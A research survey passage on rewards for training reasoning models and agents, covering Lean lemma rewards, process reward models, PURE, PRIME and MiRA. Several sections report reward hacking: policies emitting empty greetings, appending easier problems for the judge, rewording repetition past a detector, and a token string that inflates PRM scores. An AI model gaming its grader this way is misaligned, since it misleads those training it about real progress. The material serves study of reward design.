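Rewarding a more direct measure of progress did not help either. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) reports that a reward for reducing the number of open goals did slightly worse than a plain reward for success or failure. One likely reason is that the number of open goals is a poor guide to how much work is left. A tactic that splits a hard goal into two easy ones gets no reward, although it may be the key step in the proof.

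### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

A lemma is a smaller theorem that helps prove a larger one. In Lean, a prover can work on each lemma separately and keep the ones it has proved. If each stage of the ten-stage task from the first section were a separate lemma, proving them all would take 20 attempts on average instead of 1,024. *Prover Agent* (2025) contains a general version of this result, which assumes that success on each lemma is independent of the others. The reduction is largest when the lemmas are about equally difficult.

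Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, mainly used lemmas as new training problems. A large general model, DeepSeek-V3, planned each proof and wrote the intermediate statements in Lean, leaving their proofs blank. A 7-billion-parameter prover then tried to write the missing proofs. Each lemma is a complete task with its own outcome reward, so adding lemmas makes success more frequent without changing what counts as success.

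When the small prover could not prove a theorem directly but proved all its lemmas, the team combined the lemma proofs into a full proof. They first trained a 671-billion-parameter model on hundreds of these proofs, together with DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise, with a penalty early in reinforcement learning for leaving out planned lemmas. Ren and colleagues say that this penalty improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems. The model proved 82.4% of the MiniF2F test problems with 32 attempts each and 88.9% with 8,192. It also solved 49 of the 658 university competition problems in PutnamBench.

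Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, rewarded the choice of lemmas itself. Their model proves that computer programs meet their specifications, which is a mathematical task although the subject is code. Given a goal G, the model proposes lemmas L₁ to L_k, along with a proof that they imply G. The reward is zero unless Lean accepts this proof and a program called quickcheck, which tries random inputs, finds no counterexample to any lemma. If both checks pass, the reward is

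S = max(1 − D / d(G), 0), where D = T × log(e^(d(L₁)/T) + … + e^(d(L_k)/T)).

Here d counts the logical and program operations in a statement, and D is a smooth version of the largest count among the lemmas. In one example, the goal has 18 operations and its two lemmas have 7 and 8. If the smoothing constant T is 1, D is about 8.3 and the reward is 0.54.

In this field, given one problem that the system solved and one that it didn't, using the count to tell which was solved gave the right answer about 90% of the time. The count is still crude, since Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line but took more than three centuries to prove.

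The system proved 62.0% of 427 tasks, compared with 23.8% for the best other prover, which used a different search budget. Most of this performance came from splitting the goals and imitating larger models, and little came from the reward. On one set of tasks, an off-the-shelf model proved 19.6% in single attempts and 54.4% when another model supplied the lemmas. In a single run, reinforcement learning added 1.1 to 3.2 points to the trained system's results.

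### What Lean cannot supply

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but someone has to write that statement and make sure it means what they intended. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, the programs and their specifications were already in Lean, but quickcheck still found counterexamples to 47 of the 427 statements, so in those tasks the program or its specification was wrong.

Lean's conventions make such errors easy to miss. For example, it defines 1/0 as 0 and assigns the value 0 to an infinite sum that doesn't converge. A statement that doesn't require a sum to converge can therefore be false, or easy to prove, for reasons unrelated to the intended problem. In *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), Jiangjie Chen, Wenxiang Chen and colleagues tried their system on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and found that it had proved only a trivial or simplified version of some of them, because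 the formal statement was wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* lists this mismatch between the formal statement and the intended problem among the errors that remain even when a program computes the reward.

The other thing missing is a useful set of lemmas. In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, a separate model turns a proof in ordinary language into a plan of lemmas. It receives a reward of +1 if the plan has at least three lemmas, Lean verifies that the lemmas would prove the theorem if true, and a language model gives the plan a quality score of at least 0.7. Otherwise it receives −1. The language model considers whether the lemmas are true and easier than the original theorem, so the reward still depends partly on a model's judgment.

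The prover that fills in these plans trained only on outcomes, with a reward of +1 for a complete proof and −1 for anything else. The full system still solved 580 of 660 PutnamBench problems. The prover could check lemmas with Lean as it worked, and the team had removed training problems the prover could never solve. Under these conditions, it could learn from Lean's feedback on each lemma without a reward for proving that lemma.

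### Paying for good reasoning only when the answer is right

Most mathematical proofs are not in Lean. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, looked for subgoals in ordinary exam problems. They collected 151 problems with three linked questions, in which the first two prepare for the third. The third usually asks for a proof. During training, the prompt includes solutions to the first two questions as hints, but in tests the model gets no hints. A language model, o3-mini, compares each response with a human-written solution, decides whether it is correct and scores the reasoning from 1 to 5. If this score is p, the reward is

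s = 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4) for a correct response, and s = 0 for a wrong one.

A correct proof thus receives a reward between 0.7 and 1, and a wrong proof receives 0, however good its reasoning looks. Tu and colleagues call this rule a hard gate. They added it because a model can copy the claim it was supposed to prove and surround it with plausible but invalid steps.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with human-written hints and the gate solved 45.65% of the 46 test problems, averaged over three runs. Removing the gate lowered accuracy to 39.13%, a difference of three problems. A softer gate that still gave some reward for wrong answers resulted in 41.30%. Without a gate, 34.2% of wrong responses received reasoning scores of 3 or more, although the judge was instructed to give wrong responses at most 3.

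The group size probably made these scores more harmful. GRPO compared only two responses at a time, and normalisation turns any difference between two rewards into advantages of +1 and −1. If both proofs are wrong but one sounds better, training without the gate reinforces that proof as strongly as it would a correct one. With the gate, both earn 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

The gate doesn't guarantee policy invariance. A policy that writes correct proofs 60% of the time with top reasoning scores gets an average reward of 0.60, while one that writes them 80% of the time with the lowest scores gets 0.56. But the gate does ensure that a policy is rewarded only for proofs the judge marks correct. In a blind check of 20 random responses, the judge agreed with two of the researchers on 19.

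The improvement probably came mainly from relevant hints rather than the reasoning score. Tu and colleagues trained a general 7-billion-parameter model with the same reward but with hints from unrelated problems, and it solved 21.7% of the test problems, compared with 19.6% without hints. With relevant hints written by a model, it solved 34.8%. The relevant hints helped by making success more frequent during training, much as lemmas do for a prover.

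Lean can check a proof written in its own language, but a proof of the same theorem in ordinary language needs a judge. Whether a reliable checker exists therefore matters more than whether the task is mathematical. The subject mainly affects how hard it is to get a checker, because a mathematical problem needs an accurate formal statement before Lean can check anything.

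## Does training against a process reward model beat training on the final answer?

When no program can check the steps of a solution, a PRM can score them, and the scores can be used as training rewards. In mathematics, a much simpler alternative is to reward a correct final answer. Training with a PRM beat this alternative by a few percentage points in some experiments, but ruined the model within 25 updates in others.

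### Ranking solutions and rewarding them

Most of the PRMs described so far were used to rank finished solutions, which is easier than guiding training. In ranking, a model with fixed weights writes several solutions to a problem, and the one the PRM scores highest is chosen. In training, the model's weights change to raise the PRM's scores, so a scoring error that rarely matters in ranking can come to dominate what the model learns.

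Suppose the model replies with only "Thank you." once in 10,000 attempts, and the PRM scores this reply above any real solution. If the PRM picks the best of eight attempts, it picks this reply on about one problem in 1,250. In a training run with 512 attempts per update, the reply appears about once in 20 updates at first, but each appearance makes it more probable, until it appears in every batch.

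A PRM can therefore be good at choosing among solutions but work badly as a training reward. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on the human labels of PRM800K. Using it to choose among 1,024 solutions per problem gave a correct answer for 62.6% of MATH problems, compared with 57.4% for majority voting and 42.4% for a single attempt. When the team trained a model on the sum of this PRM's step scores, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

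PRMs also make errors when used for ranking. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a search in which a PRM repeatedly chose which partial solutions to extend. One step required x to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible, and the PRM scored it 0.973 out of 1. The search ended in a wrong answer, but the model that wrote the step was not trained to produce similar steps.

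### Why DeepSeek trained R1 without one

The best-known decision against PRMs comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1. One version, R1-Zero, learned from rules that checked its final answers and format. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, the team tried PRMs early on and dropped them for three reasons: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and a model that scores steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking". In reward hacking, the policy earns reward in ways that do not serve the reward's purpose, and the PRM then needs retraining.

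The first two reasons are the labelling problems from the section on step labels. The third is about training, and "inevitably" is a strong word for a lesson from one project's early attempts. DeepSeek also saw reward hacking without step scores, when the policy could raise its score from a learned helpfulness reward model while getting worse at complex reasoning. So part of the problem comes from learned rewards in general.

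R1 showed that a final-answer reward can be enough to train a strong reasoning model. Comparing that reward with a PRM requires training with a PRM too, so R1's success alone can't establish which is easier to hack. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), a survey, nevertheless takes that success as a demonstration that PRMs are easier to hack than outcome rewards.

### Adding up step scores

Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards in an attempt, which does not suit a PRM's scores. Suppose each score is the PRM's estimated probability that a step is correct. The table compares four ways of combining these scores, each applied to four responses: a four-step solution, a faulty version of it, the faulty version padded with four sentences that restate the problem, and a polite greeting.

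| Response | Step scores | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Mistake in step 3 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Same mistake, padded | as above, then 0.9 four times | 6.5 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Greeting | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Under the sum, a single restatement raises the faulty solution's score to 3.8, above the correct one's. The average also rises with padding, because correct filler dilutes the mistake's low score. The product, which *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) uses to score partial solutions, falls with every added step, so it favours shorter solutions, even among correct ones. Only the minimum is unaffected by the padding. But the greeting beats the correct solution under every rule except the sum, because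 it contains no errors for the PRM to penalise.

Cheng and colleagues built their method, PURE, around the minimum. If step w has the lowest score in a solution of n steps, the return from step t is

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) for t ≤ w, and G_t = 0 for t > w.

Each step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score, because those steps led to it, and later steps get nothing. In practice, the program multiplies each score r_i by a weight proportional to e^(−r_i/T), with T set to 0.1, and sums the results as usual. In the faulty solution above, step 3 receives 99.7% of the weight, and the total is about 0.20 with or without the padding.

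One solution from the team's training run had three planning steps followed by six working steps, some of them wrong. Summation gave the planning steps advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and gave all six working steps negative ones. The update therefore encouraged the model to plan and discouraged it from working through the problem. Using the minimum instead made all nine advantages slightly negative, with the largest penalty on the first wrong step.

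Models trained on the sum learned to plan without solving the problem. When asked for the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, one model wrote seven titled steps about which identities to use but never calculated anything. Each step was reasonable, so a PRM that judges correctness was unlikely to give them low scores.

### Changing the number of steps

The minimum removes one incentive to change the number of steps, but the baseline can create another. Cheng and colleagues first tried subtracting the average step score of the other attempts from every step. If that average is 0.1 and two solutions each have a total reward of 0.8, a one-step solution keeps an advantage of 0.7, while an eight-step solution is left with 0. The model learned to leave out the blank lines between its steps, so the PRM treated the whole solution as one step. One such solution, for a triangle with two sides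 of 34 and a base of 32, misplaced a corner so that one of the equal sides measured 32, and got √545 for a length that should be 30. A baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps fixed the problem.

Rahman and colleagues found the same behaviour with a different reward design, taken from earlier work, when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with their ScalePRM judge. The model packed its entire solution into one step. Each step earned +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps in the solution, and the training program then subtracted the average over all steps in the group. A fully correct solution with K steps therefore earned a total of 1 minus K times the average, so when the average was positive, the total was highest at K = 1.

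They also saw the opposite. Another of their rewards was

0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (1 if the judge accepts the solution, otherwise 0).

For one problem, the model's solution took 19 steps at update 80 and 39 at update 270, when it spread ordinary additions over several lines. If three steps are wrong in both versions, the share of correct steps rises from 84% to 92%, which raises the reward by 0.03. That small increase is enough to affect GRPO training because, when the judge gives every attempt the same verdict, normalisation scales up small differences in the reward's first term into full-size advantages.

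In a third design, longer solutions also made the judge less accurate. A filter excluded correct steps in failed solutions and wrong steps in successful ones from training, which should have made the updates more precise. Without a penalty for extra steps, the solutions grew so long that the judge found few of their mistakes, and the filter had little effect.

### Empty replies, extra problems and repetition

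PURE's minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. When Cheng and colleagues used the PRM as the only reward, every run eventually ended in replies such as "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. In the run they describe in most detail, this began around update 270, when the PRM's reward rose while accuracy fell sharply. Their PRM scores each step using only the text before it, so it gives a high score to an opening that would be fine in a real solution, even when nothing follows. In reward shaping, setting the final potential to zero guards against the same mistake.

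Rahman and colleagues' judge closes this gap by reading the whole response before giving a verdict, but the model could still earn full marks without solving the given problem. It would attempt that problem, then append an unrelated one that it could solve, and the judge would grade the appended problem. Within 50 to 100 updates, the training reward reached 1.0 while accuracy fell to almost zero. The team then required exactly one final answer with nothing after it.

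Repetition can also cause a late collapse in a run that had seemed healthy. Cheng and colleagues trained a model with both the PRM and some verified answers, but doubled the weight of the PRM's scores. For 360 updates, only responses with wrong answers were long and repetitive, which did no harm. At update 361, some responses with correct answers became repetitive too. The final-answer reward contributed to the problem because it checked only the answer, so it rewarded these responses. The run collapsed by update 365. Cheng and colleagues tried giving repetitive responses zero reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which their detector missed.

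*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports something similar from training a model to write critiques. The process reward measured how well the model's critiques matched human critiques. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers changed the judge's instructions so that the judge first looked for repeated arguments.

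Simple changes solved several of these problems, but Cheng and colleagues found no reliable way to detect the reworded repetition. Even the successful fixes came only after a run had failed, and debugging a reward this way wastes time and compute.

### Testing PRMs before training

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for such weaknesses in PRMs from two families. Skywork's PRMs, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimate the chance of success, and the tests used their score at the last step. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM from Zhang and colleagues, which did well on ProcessBench, is designed to find the first error, and the tests used its lowest score across steps.

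Rewording a solution without changing its mathematics usually moved the scores by less than 0.1, as it should with a good PRM. But deleting the question also had little effect, lowering the average score by 0.20 for the larger Skywork model and by 0.07 for Qwen's. Both PRMs could therefore give high scores to solutions without the problem in their input.

The team then searched for token strings that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. One 100-token string raised the smaller Skywork model's average score on eight faulty solutions from 0.24 to 0.95. The same string raised the scores of eight solutions to other problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The attack mostly failed on the larger Skywork model and failed completely on Qwen's PRM.

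This resistance did not carry over to training. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult competition, with a PRM's score as the only reward. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to 0%. The model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." and stop. Using the minimum does not prevent this, as the greeting in the table shows.

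With the smaller Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The model wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out what the PRM was rewarding, the team had another model reword the trained model's solutions to new problems. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 before training, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but given the low accuracy, it can't have come from much better mathematics either.

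The experiment shows that ordinary training quickly exposes a PRM's weaknesses, even when nobody is trying to attack it. A PRM can have these weaknesses even if it scores well on a benchmark or resists one kind of attack. The experiment does not show that a PRM spoils training that would otherwise succeed, because the problems were far too hard for such a small model and accuracy would probably have stayed low under any reward.

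### Adding a few verified answers

PRMs have shown the most encouraging results when combined with the final-answer reward they were supposed to replace. Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 MATH problems. One version of each model learned from final answers alone and another from the PRM alone, using the minimum. A third learned from the PRM on every problem and from final answers on a random tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, in percent.

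| Starting model | Before training | Final answers | PRM | PRM and 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training on the PRM alone did about as well as training on final answers, and combining the two did best with all three models. Runs that used the PRM reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% as many updates as runs without it. The scores come from the best saved version of each model, so the PRM column leaves out the collapse that came later. Training on the sum of the process rewards collapsed at update 25, with or without verified answers.

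The five-point gain in the middle row is uncertain because most of it comes from AMC23, a test with only 40 questions. Training with the combined reward produced 33 correct answers on that test, compared with 24 for the final-answer reward. On the other four tests, the combined reward averages 46.0% and the final-answer reward 45.3%. For the other two models, the combined reward still leads by about 3.5 points without AMC23, so some of the benefit is probably real.

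The combination also needed only 800 verified answers instead of 8,000. This would help where verified answers are scarce, but they weren't scarce here, and the PRM depended on hundreds of thousands of human labels.

### A judge in place of the answer key

Rahman and colleagues used no answer key and still got better results than training on final answers. Their judge writes out a check of each step, labels the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the solution. The reward was 1 if the judge accepted the solution and its format was valid, and 0 otherwise. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 47.4% with this reward, compared with 43.9% for training on final answers and 34.5% before either kind of training. With a version of the judge that labelled the steps without writing out its checks, accuracy was 44.1%.

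Averaging over 16 attempts per problem gives nearly the same gap, 3.7 points, so the gap is not due to chance in sampling a single answer. Random rewards produced no improvement. But the judge had learned from a 32-billion-parameter verifier, so the 7-billion-parameter policy also benefited indirectly from a much larger model, a benefit that an answer key can't provide.

The reward in this experiment is also a single number for the whole solution. It depends on the process, so a right answer that follows from bad reasoning may be rejected, but it gives every token the same credit, as a final-answer reward does. So the 3.5-point gain is not evidence for better credit assignment. The team tested credit assignment most clearly with the method that ignores correct steps in failed solutions and wrong steps in successful ones. It averaged 44.0% on three tests, compared with 41.1% for the verdict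 alone. Another method using the step labels scored 41.2%, no better than ignoring them. Rahman and colleagues suggest that steps are hard to use in GRPO because steps in different solutions to a problem are not directly comparable.

### Rewarding changes in the chance of success

Many of these failures arise because correct steps are rewarded even when they are useless. Setlur and colleagues (*Rewarding Progress*, 2024) instead rewarded each step for how much it changed the estimated chance of success. They estimated this chance from continuations, as in Monte Carlo step labeling, then trained a reward model to predict the change.

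Suppose the chance of a correct final answer is 0.5 at the start of the faulty solution. The first two steps raise it to 0.6 and 0.7, the mistake lowers it to 0.1, and the wrong final answer lowers it to 0. Each step earns the change it causes, so the rewards are +0.1, +0.1, −0.6 and −0.1. A restatement leaves the chance unchanged and earns 0. A greeting that ends the attempt lowers the chance from 0.5 to 0 and earns −0.5, provided the reward model detects that the attempt has ended.

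The step rewards add up to −0.5 for any wrong solution and +0.5 for any right one, which is the final-answer reward minus a constant. As in potential-based shaping, they change when credit arrives but not which solutions are best. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved a general version in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. Any policy can finish the solutions, even a poor one, and using its exact advantages as step rewards still gives the same best policy as the original reward.

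They also proved that this fails if the reward is the chance of success, which Monte Carlo step labels estimate. For example, suppose a task has three steps and two routes. The plain route always ends with a reward of 0.6. The clever route ends with a reward of 1 if the last step is right and 0 otherwise. The policy that supplies the estimates always starts on the plain route, but if placed on the clever route, it gets the last step right 20% of the time.

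| Route, with the right last step | True reward | Chance of success as step reward | Change as step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Clever | 1.0 | 0.2 + 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.4 | −0.4 + 0 + 0.8 = 0.4 |

Adding up the chances of success favours the plain route, because the agent spends longer in states from which the policy used to estimate those chances does well. Rewarding the change in the chance of success at each step ranks the routes correctly. Jia and colleagues show that using the chance of success itself as a step reward can, in the worst case, lose at least a third of the maximum reward.

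Their guarantee for changes allows for errors in the reward model, but the possible loss depends on how well the model's training data covers every state that any policy might reach. Coverage is poor in the hacking cases above, because serious attempts at problems include few replies that consist of "Happy Birthday." Even accurate estimates do not ensure faster learning. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, discussed in the section on shaping, credits of this kind gave little or no benefit.

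### Learning step rewards from outcomes

PRIME, from *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), gets step rewards without step labels or repeated continuations. Its reward model is a language model that starts as a copy of a reference model. The reward for a token is

β × log(probability under the reward model / probability under the reference model),

where β is a constant. If the reward model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the reward is 0.69β. Adding up the tokens gives a score for the whole solution, and training adjusts the reward model until this score predicts whether the final answer is right. The token rewards come out as a by-product. Because the method needs only final answers, the team can keep updating the reward model on the policy's latest solutions, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit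 an old mistake.

PRIME still ultimately relies on the answer key, which limits both the harm its step rewards can do and their independence from the final answer. Two comparisons by other teams put its accuracy close to that of plain final-answer training. Cheng and colleagues list PRIME at 48.9% on their five tests, against 48.3% for their own model trained on final answers. Rahman and colleagues list it at 43.6% on their six tests, against 43.9% for final-answer training. The models differ in training data and other details, so these comparisons can't settle whether implicit step rewards help, but they suggest that any advantage in final accuracy is small.

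### What a theorem says about final answers

Jia and colleagues' main theorem suggests that outcome feedback is not much worse than step feedback in principle. It compares two versions of a fixed collection of past attempts, one with the true reward for every step and one with only the total reward for each attempt. A learner given only the totals uses least squares to fit a function that assigns a reward to each step, so that the rewards in each attempt add up as closely as possible to its total. It can then pass these estimates to any method that needs step rewards.

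For any policy, the theorem bounds the gap between the reward that this function predicts and the true one. Up to a constant factor, the gap is at most

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n),

where H is the number of steps, n the number of attempts, N the number of candidate functions and δ the probability that the bound fails. The important quantity is C, the coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the old data includes it.

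Suppose an agent sets ten switches in turn, and its reward is the share it sets correctly. The old data comes from an agent that set them at random. Only one attempt in 1,024 is perfect, so a method that relied on perfect attempts would need a lot of data. But each correct setting appears in half of the attempts, so C is 2. The learner can work out what each switch contributes by comparing the rewards of different attempts. The theorem shows that this much smaller ratio for single steps is enough for outcome feedback, which researchers had expected to depend on the ratio for whole attempts.

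Language models gain little from this. The switches have a low C because the state records only which switch comes next. For a language model, the state is the entire text so far, so the model can reach a given final state only by writing one particular solution. C is therefore as large as the ratio for whole attempts, which is 1,024 in this example and far larger for a real solution. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for token-level training when they discuss a related method.

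The theorem also doesn't cover exploration. It assumes fixed data, and learners that collect their own data are left to future work. If an agent has never succeeded, every total reward in its data is zero, so there is nothing to divide among the steps. With C held constant, the bound also allows the number of attempts needed to grow with the cube of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long could need a thousand times as many attempts.

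The theorem is also limited because, in it, step feedback means only the individual step rewards that add up to the total. If a task gives a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise, every step before the last has a reward of 0, so the step rewards are no more informative than the total. A human label that marks the third line as wrong adds information that the task's reward doesn't contain, and the theorem doesn't cover how such labels compare with final answers.

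### When the right answer is too rare

An experiment by Clay and colleagues on a single competition problem helps explain when such outside information matters. When the model rarely found the right answer, rewarding intermediate results worked far better than rewarding the final answer. The team also tested a version that had first been trained on the correct solution and already succeeded in 26.6% of attempts. The two rewards then gave almost the same result, 86.7% and 85.9%, because this version found the right answer often enough to learn from it without the extra reward.

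A third version had been trained to avoid the correct solution and never produced it. With the reward for intermediate results, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it still never gave the right answer. The five intermediate results were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, which add up to 0.6, so the model appears to have earned nearly all the partial credit. Intermediate rewards can teach a model every step but the last, but the model still has to produce the last step by chance at least once before that step can be rewarded.

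The researchers expected the model to exploit their reward, so they added safeguards. Later results earned more than earlier ones to give the model a reason to continue. The model lost 0.3 for repeating the same reasoning without reaching the answer and 0.5 for omitting a properly marked final answer. A right answer always earned 1 before penalties. This design worked for one problem whose solution the researchers knew in detail. A PRM for thousands of unfamiliar problems can use the same penalties, but it has to detect progress without a detailed solution as a guide.

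### Rewarding reasoning that people endorse

There is also a safety argument for process rewards that does not depend on higher accuracy. A final-answer reward reinforces any reasoning that ends in the right answer. In ProcessBench, about half of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers contained a wrong step, and training on answers would reinforce those steps too. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which studies shortcuts on science benchmarks, notes that a final-answer reward is the same whether the model derived the answer or found it by guessing and checking. It conjectures that this is why models take shortcuts, and proposes penalising the process as well as the outcome, but has not tested this in training.

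In mathematics, a shortcut to the right answer may do little harm. Shortcuts are more worrying in tasks such as running a business or doing research, where a model might get good results by deceiving someone or taking a risk that nobody has noticed. If people reward only the steps they understand and approve of, the model has less reason to discover such methods, and people have a better chance of predicting what it will do. The main objection is that a model rewarded for acceptable reasoning may learn to write it for the judge while reaching its answers in some other way.

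## What can be done when no program can check an agent's progress?

Suppose an agent has to post a question in an online sports forum, asking for running shoes under $100. The stages are easy to list: open the forum, start a new post, write the question and submit it. But a website doesn't output a message after each stage, the way ALFWorld does when an agent picks up an object, so somebody would have to write a separate test for every stage of every task. In other tasks, such as reaching an agreement in a conversation, no program can check even the final result. The substitutes for such checks range from rules that catch obvious mistakes to models that learn to recognize progress from thousands of attempts.

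### Penalising steps that achieve nothing

Even if a program can't recognise progress, it can often recognise a wasted step. Diao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HIPIF*, use this to train agents that write their own subgoals. After each action, the agent judges whether it has completed its current subgoal, and if so it writes the next one. It gets no reward for declaring a subgoal complete, so it has little reason to make false claims. Instead, fixed rules subtract reward in four cases:

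- A subgoal mentions an object that doesn't appear in the environment.
- A subgoal in a successful attempt ends with a message such as "Nothing happens".
- The agent repeats an action under the same subgoal and sees the same result.
- The agent's output breaks the required format.

The score for a step is the attempt's final reward plus any penalties for that step. The training program compares the scores of all steps in a group of attempts. If every attempt fails, the agent can still learn from the penalties, because steps with obvious mistakes score lower than the rest. But an agent can avoid every penalty by wandering somewhere new at each step. The penalties discourage some useless actions, but they don't indicate which other actions lead to the goal.

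### Asking a general model for a score

A language model can read and score an attempt without being trained as a reward model, but such judges often give different attempts the same score. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that this happened in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench.

One remedy is to average all the scores the judge might have written, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 20. If the judge gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 14 and a 40% chance of a 15, the average is 14.4. If it gives another attempt a 60% chance of a 14 and a 40% chance of a 13, the average is 13.6. An ordinary judge would write 14 for both. The final score is the average over several criteria and several readings of the same attempt.

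The team tested this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same terminal task. The judge scored the successful attempt higher in 73.1% of pairs when it used only its most likely score, and in 77.5% when it used its twenty most likely scores. Combining three criteria gave 78.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so the judge is useful, but it still scores the failed attempt higher in about one pair in five.

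The judge also depends on what the agent happened to record. In one pair, both agents rewrote a slow database query to run faster. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its results with those of the new one. The other agent never made this comparison on the real database. The judge described this difference in mild terms, and a weak preference like this disappears when a judge rounds its score.

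As a training reward, these scores let agents learn from less experience than a sparse reward did, by a factor of about 1.8 in simulated robot tasks and about 1.1 in mathematics. Neither test involved web tasks, and a program can check final results in both fields. Kwok and colleagues also report that the judge's scores rise steadily during robot attempts, with a correlation of 0.966 between score and time. This is weak evidence that the judge detects progress, because a judge that simply gave later steps higher scores would reach a correlation of 1.

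### Subgoals written by a language model

Asking a judge about specific subgoals narrows what it has to decide. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) does this in MiRA, a training method from Google DeepMind. The researchers first studied how agents fail on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. In 42% to 49% of failures, the agent got stuck partway and repeated itself, which suggested that rewarding agents for getting further might help.

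In MiRA, a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the task, looks at the first page, and writes a list of subgoals, typically four. For the question about running shoes, it wrote the four stages listed above. During training, Gemini also reads the record of each attempt and decides, step by step, which subgoals the agent has completed. A smaller model decides whether the whole attempt succeeded.

A good checkpoint is one that every successful attempt must pass, but some of Gemini's subgoals describe only one of several possible routes. One task is to like all of a user's posts in a particular forum, and the first subgoal is to open that forum. An agent could instead start from the user's profile page. For a question about recent Xbox controllers, the first subgoal is to search Wikipedia, although the answer may be available elsewhere.

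Wang and colleagues measured how well completing every subgoal predicted success. They found that 79% of the attempts that completed every subgoal succeeded (precision 0.79), and 60% of the successful attempts had completed every subgoal (recall 0.60). At these rates, if 43 of 100 attempts succeed, about 33 complete every subgoal, about 7 of those fail, and about 17 successful attempts miss at least one subgoal.

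The share of subgoals completed predicts success better than the all-or-nothing test. Its AUROC is 0.84, meaning a randomly chosen success has a higher share than a randomly chosen failure about 84% of the time, with ties counted as half. Success also became more likely with each additional subgoal completed.

Writing six subgoals for each task instead of three raised precision from 0.73 to 0.85 but lowered recall from 0.61 to 0.56, because a successful agent had more subgoals to miss. The subgoals also predicted success better for stronger agents. With the same subgoals and checker, the AUROC was 0.79 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini had written the subgoals, so it probably tended to follow the routes they described. This pattern is unfortunate for training because weaker agents most need a reliable signal.

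### From completed subgoals to a reward

A count of completed subgoals stays flat for several steps and then jumps. MiRA turns it into a smooth label for each step. If there are K subgoals, and the agent completes number j at step t_j and the next one at step t_{j+1}, the label for a step t between them is

p_t = [j + (t − t_j) / (t_{j+1} − t_j)] / K.

In one example, an agent makes a nine-step attempt and completes its three subgoals at steps 2, 4 and 6. The progress label is 0.33 at step 2, 0.50 at step 3 and 0.67 at step 4. MiRA spreads the last subgoal's share of the label over steps 5 to 9, so the label is 0.80 at step 6 and reaches 1 only at step 9. This gives the agent a reason to carry out the closing actions, such as checking the page and ending the task.

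A model called the potential critic learns to predict these labels from the goal, the agent's past actions and the current page. It trains only on successful attempts, and for its initial training the team also removed attempts of 15 steps or more and those in which the agent kept repeating an action. The labels therefore come from routes that worked, but the potential critic has no examples of dead ends. Every step between two subgoals also gets an equal share of the progress, even a step that opened the wrong menu.

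A separate value critic learns from both successes and failures to predict the chance that an attempt will succeed. The reward for each step is then

r′ = r + α × [P(s′) − P(s)],

where r is the final reward for success, P is the potential critic's prediction and α is the shaping weight, set to 0.3. An action that raises the predicted progress from 0.25 to 0.50 earns an extra 0.075.

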